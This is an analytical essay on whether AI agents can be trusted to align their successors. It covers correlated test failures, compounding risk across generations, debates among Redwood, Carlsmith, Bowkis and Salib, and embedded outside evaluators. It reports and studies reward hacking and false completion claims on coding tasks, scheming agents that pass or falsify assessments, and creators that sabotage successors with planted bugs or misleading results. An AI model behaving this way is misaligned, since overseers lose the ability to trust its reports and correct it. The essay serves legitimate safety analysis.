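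The third premise can hold without any intent to deceive. When reviewers reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they catch. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work under pressure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but agents are taking on work that is harder to check, and producing more of it.

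Science usually recovers from poor judgement because later results expose it. Most physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea, and the delay did little harm. The fourth premise seems too strong for ordinary faults in AI systems, which developers find after release and correct in the next model. The premise is much more convincing for an agent that behaves well until it can do something irreversible.

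### Three tests that miss the same agent

Suppose the company starts with a 20% chance that the new agent is misaligned. It runs three tests, each of which misses a misaligned agent 10% of the time and never fails a sound one. Let *q* be the share of misaligned agents that would pass all three. If the agent passes them all, the remaining risk that it is misaligned is

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

The individual miss rates don't determine *q*, which could be anything from zero to 10%.

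| How the misses are related | *q* | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Any two tests are independent, but whenever two miss, so does the third | 1% | about 1 in 400 |
| All three always miss the same agents | 10% | 1 in 41 |

When the misses coincide, a single pass lowers the risk to 1 in 41, and the second and third tests lower it no further. The middle row is more troubling in practice, because someone who compared the tests two at a time would find no correlation, yet the risk is ten times what independence would imply. Bowkis and colleagues warn that bodies of research can have this kind of hidden structure.

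Suppose agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not agent N+1 was scheming. If the risk of scheming was 20% before the papers, no number of papers that rely on the theory can bring it below about 2.4%. The developer could therefore be far too confident even if every paper is correct given its assumptions.

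The correlation can also change without warning. If agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

### A small risk, repeated

Now suppose that each generation has a 2% chance of being misaligned despite a reassuring assessment, and that these failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in ten generations is

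1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If each generation carries an independent 2% risk of failure, the risk of at least one failure over fifty generations is about 64%. To keep the total risk at 2% over ten generations, the developer would have to reduce the risk at each step to about 0.2%.

Real failures probably wouldn't be independent. If all ten assessments rely on the same theory, the chance that any of them fails could be as low as 2%, but they would all fail together if the theory were mistaken. One failure could also cause the next, because a scheming agent that passed its assessment could write a false assessment of its successor.

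A chain of trained agents could also recover from misalignment, whereas in the chain of formal theories each agent can only trust a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Suppose that whenever a generation is misaligned, there is a 50% chance that somebody notices and corrects the fault in the next. The probability that the current generation is misaligned then levels off at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or just under 4%, however long the chain. But the chance that at least one of the first ten is misaligned is 18%. Correction therefore helps a great deal unless the first misaligned generation does damage the developer cannot survive, in which case it helps very little.

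The correction also has to work. If a test reveals scheming and the developer trains the agent until it passes, the training may have removed the scheming or only taught the agent to pass the test. A developer that can't tell which happened doesn't know whether its repair rate is 50% or close to zero.

### The case for handing over anyway

A developer could hand over the remaining safety work in three ways. It could give one AI system the whole job of making far more capable systems safe. It could have the system build a somewhat better successor, which would take over the job and do the same. Or it could ask the system for advice on whether to trust it with either task. Asking for advice makes sense only if the developer already has good evidence that the adviser is honest, since a scheming adviser would recommend itself. With that evidence, the adviser might raise problems that human researchers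 had missed.

Supporters of handing over compare it with the realistic alternative, continued oversight by people who also make mistakes and leak secrets. If agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, the person who approves each release may understand almost none of the work behind it. On this view, the agents must be more capable than the people they replace at every part of the job, and at least as trustworthy. Ordinary testing can show a lot about their capability, but trustworthiness is much harder to establish.

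Small steps are supposed to help with this. An agent that has proved reliable on three-month projects would have to align a successor for six-month projects, which is far easier than aligning a superintelligence. A sudden change in behaviour on such similar work would be surprising unless the agent had been waiting for an opportunity to betray the developer, so the developer could concentrate on ruling that out. This seems right about dramatic betrayals, but an agent can also fail through poor judgement. It might follow every instruction and still misjudge how much ten papers depend on one theory, because nobody trained it well on that kind of question.

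Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives more demanding conditions. Deferring means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The systems must not be scheming, must remain open to correction by some group of people, and must do good work on open-ended problems where nobody can check the result. They must also be wise enough to notice when their successors are falling short.

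If the first systems meet these conditions well enough, they should make their successors even more aligned and wiser. A Redwood Research essay calls this region of self-improvement a "Basin of Good Deference". The essay expresses fair confidence that something like it exists, but says it may be very hard to reach. It puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90%, given a good start and roughly a month's lead over outside dangers. If the risk is spread evenly over ten generations, a 90% chance of overall success allows each generation about a 1% chance of failure.

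The essay recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of top human experts. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and even these might work more than thirty times as fast as people. It also says that deferring in a rush would pose huge risks, and that more time for safety work would be much better.

### Where the disagreement lies

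In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith had already answered part of the pessimistic argument. He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work improves a number, such as a model's score on a benchmark. Other work resembles experimental science, where researchers interpret results, make predictions and test them. Conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has no such tests, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

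Carlsmith believes much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. If one agent reports that a training method reduces deception, another team can repeat the experiment on a different model. He would automate this work first and use it to improve the tools for checking conceptual work, for instance by running many experiments on debate. People could keep evaluating the results, so automating the research wouldn't require handing over responsibility for its safety.

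Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues identify this step as one of two particularly important tasks that are hard to supervise. Both sides therefore agree that people can check many individual experiments and that the final judgement is harder, but they disagree about how much harder. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a safety case for the first expert-level AI researchers won't need major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that even small choices within experiments, such as which behaviours to look for, involve the same kind of difficult judgement.

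Bowkis and his co-authors disagree with Redwood Research less than it first appears. Redwood's figure of over 90% assumes a good start, and its essay sets aside scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests misleading, including an agent's awareness that it is being tested. Bowkis and his co-authors ask how a developer would know that it had made a good start. Both could be right, since the basin might exist even if developers can't tell whether their agents are in it. But the 90% figure can't then serve as a developer's overall estimate. If the developer is only 70% sure of a good start, and a bad one leads to failure, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

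Bowkis and colleagues suggest two experiments that could settle some of this. In the first, a red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with AI help. The second tests whether agents can forecast sets of related events. Such forecasts require combining correlated evidence, and anyone can look up the outcomes later. Good results in both experiments would make Carlsmith's optimism considerably more convincing.

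### When the creator has reason not to build

If a creator can't verify that its successor will share its goals, it may have its own reason to stop training it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He reasons that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons that it threatens people. It may want something different, and it will be better at getting it.

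Copying the reward doesn't solve the problem. In Salib's example, training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It trains a stronger AI with the same reward, but the new one finds casting clips more efficient and comes to value that instead. The two now compete for the same metal. An experiment shows how an AI's goal can come to differ from its reward. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in a game with more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although the spare keys were worthless.

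Salib thinks AI systems will learn to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and will be able to improve themselves before they can align the result. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AI systems could decide. Progress hasn't levelled off, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research. This is only weak evidence against his view, because people assign and supervise that work.

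Readers of a shorter version of the argument objected that an AI could become more capable without endangering its goals. It could use faster processors, build narrow tools, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. It could also change itself gradually and restore a backup if its goals began to drift. Salib accepts that some improvements are safer, but expects them to produce smaller gains. He adds that an AI whose goals had changed wouldn't want the old ones back. But an unchanged copy could check for drift, so his reply about backups works only if the AI has to judge its own drift.

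*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. Salib accepts that benefit but thinks the danger often outweighs it. The benefit could easily outweigh the danger for an AI that expects people to replace it soon anyway, since it has less to lose.

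A creator's caution helps the company only if the creator has the intended goal. A creator with a different goal would check whether its successor shared that goal instead. It might refuse to build the successor, or sabotage the work while appearing to help. Salib mentions corrupted data, planted bugs and misleading results as possible methods of sabotage. If the creator had learned to align successors reliably, it could give the successor its own goal, and the successor would then pass every check the creator had designed.

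An honest creator might still be the first to notice that its checks are inadequate. The company should therefore accept "I can't verify this agent" as a result. If training rewards creators only for delivering a finished successor, it will discourage them from reporting the problem.

### Tests with different weaknesses

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to three sources, which need different remedies. Agents may share weights, training data and a biased reward model. Human reviewers may share blind spots, and whole research programmes may share a theory or a method.

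Using an auditor and a judge from another developer avoids shared weights, which would help in an experiment like the one with Sonnet 5, where Claude models may have filled every role. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the same papers on how to test AI systems, so they may overlook the same things. Changing the method could help more than changing the developer. An agent that recognises tests could mislead behavioural audits by two different models, but this wouldn't affect a formal proof that every results page checks who owns the record.

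If the company's three tests all miss the same agents, the remaining risk is 1 in 41, and a hundred more tests with the same weakness would not lower it. Replacing one of the three with a test whose misses are independent of the others lowers the risk to about 1 in 400.

To measure how far its tests overlap, the company could run all of them on the same set of models with planted goals and count how many models pass every test. By the 3/N rule, about 750 such models would each have to be caught by at least one test before the company could put *q* below 0.4% and the remaining risk below 1 in 1,000. AuditBench has only 56. If the tests caught all 56, the company could put the remaining risk below about 1 in 75, provided that the models were independent and real goals were no harder to find than planted ones.

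Relying on fewer studies also leaves fewer correlations to work out. If an agent picked the most important papers, the developer would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent instead carry out a few new studies designed to capture what the body of research has shown. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. If it succeeded, people could examine the new studies closely.

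### Outside evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators bring different habits and incentives, but until recently they had mostly seen finished models and whatever else the developer chose to share. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

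METR has also reviewed a developer's own assessment, Anthropic's February account of the risks from automated research. It then published an updated review (METR, 2026) that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, and promised to publish another if the public version of the account differed in ways that affected its opinion.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This is particularly useful when an AI is the creator, because the evaluators could see which data the creator chose and which versions it discarded, instead of seeing only the finished agent and taking its training history on trust.

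In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

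Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had rejected that comparison a month earlier, when Anthropic first committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Under the October terms, METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, which answers part of this criticism. The terms don't address the social ties, which could give METR and Anthropic some of the same blind spots.

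Accenture's financial stake raises a similar question, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

By October, Anthropic was also working with another outside evaluator, SecureBio, and was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The more evaluators there are, the less likely they are to all have the same weaknesses. They could find out how much their errors overlap by examining the same models with planted goals and comparing which goals each missed.
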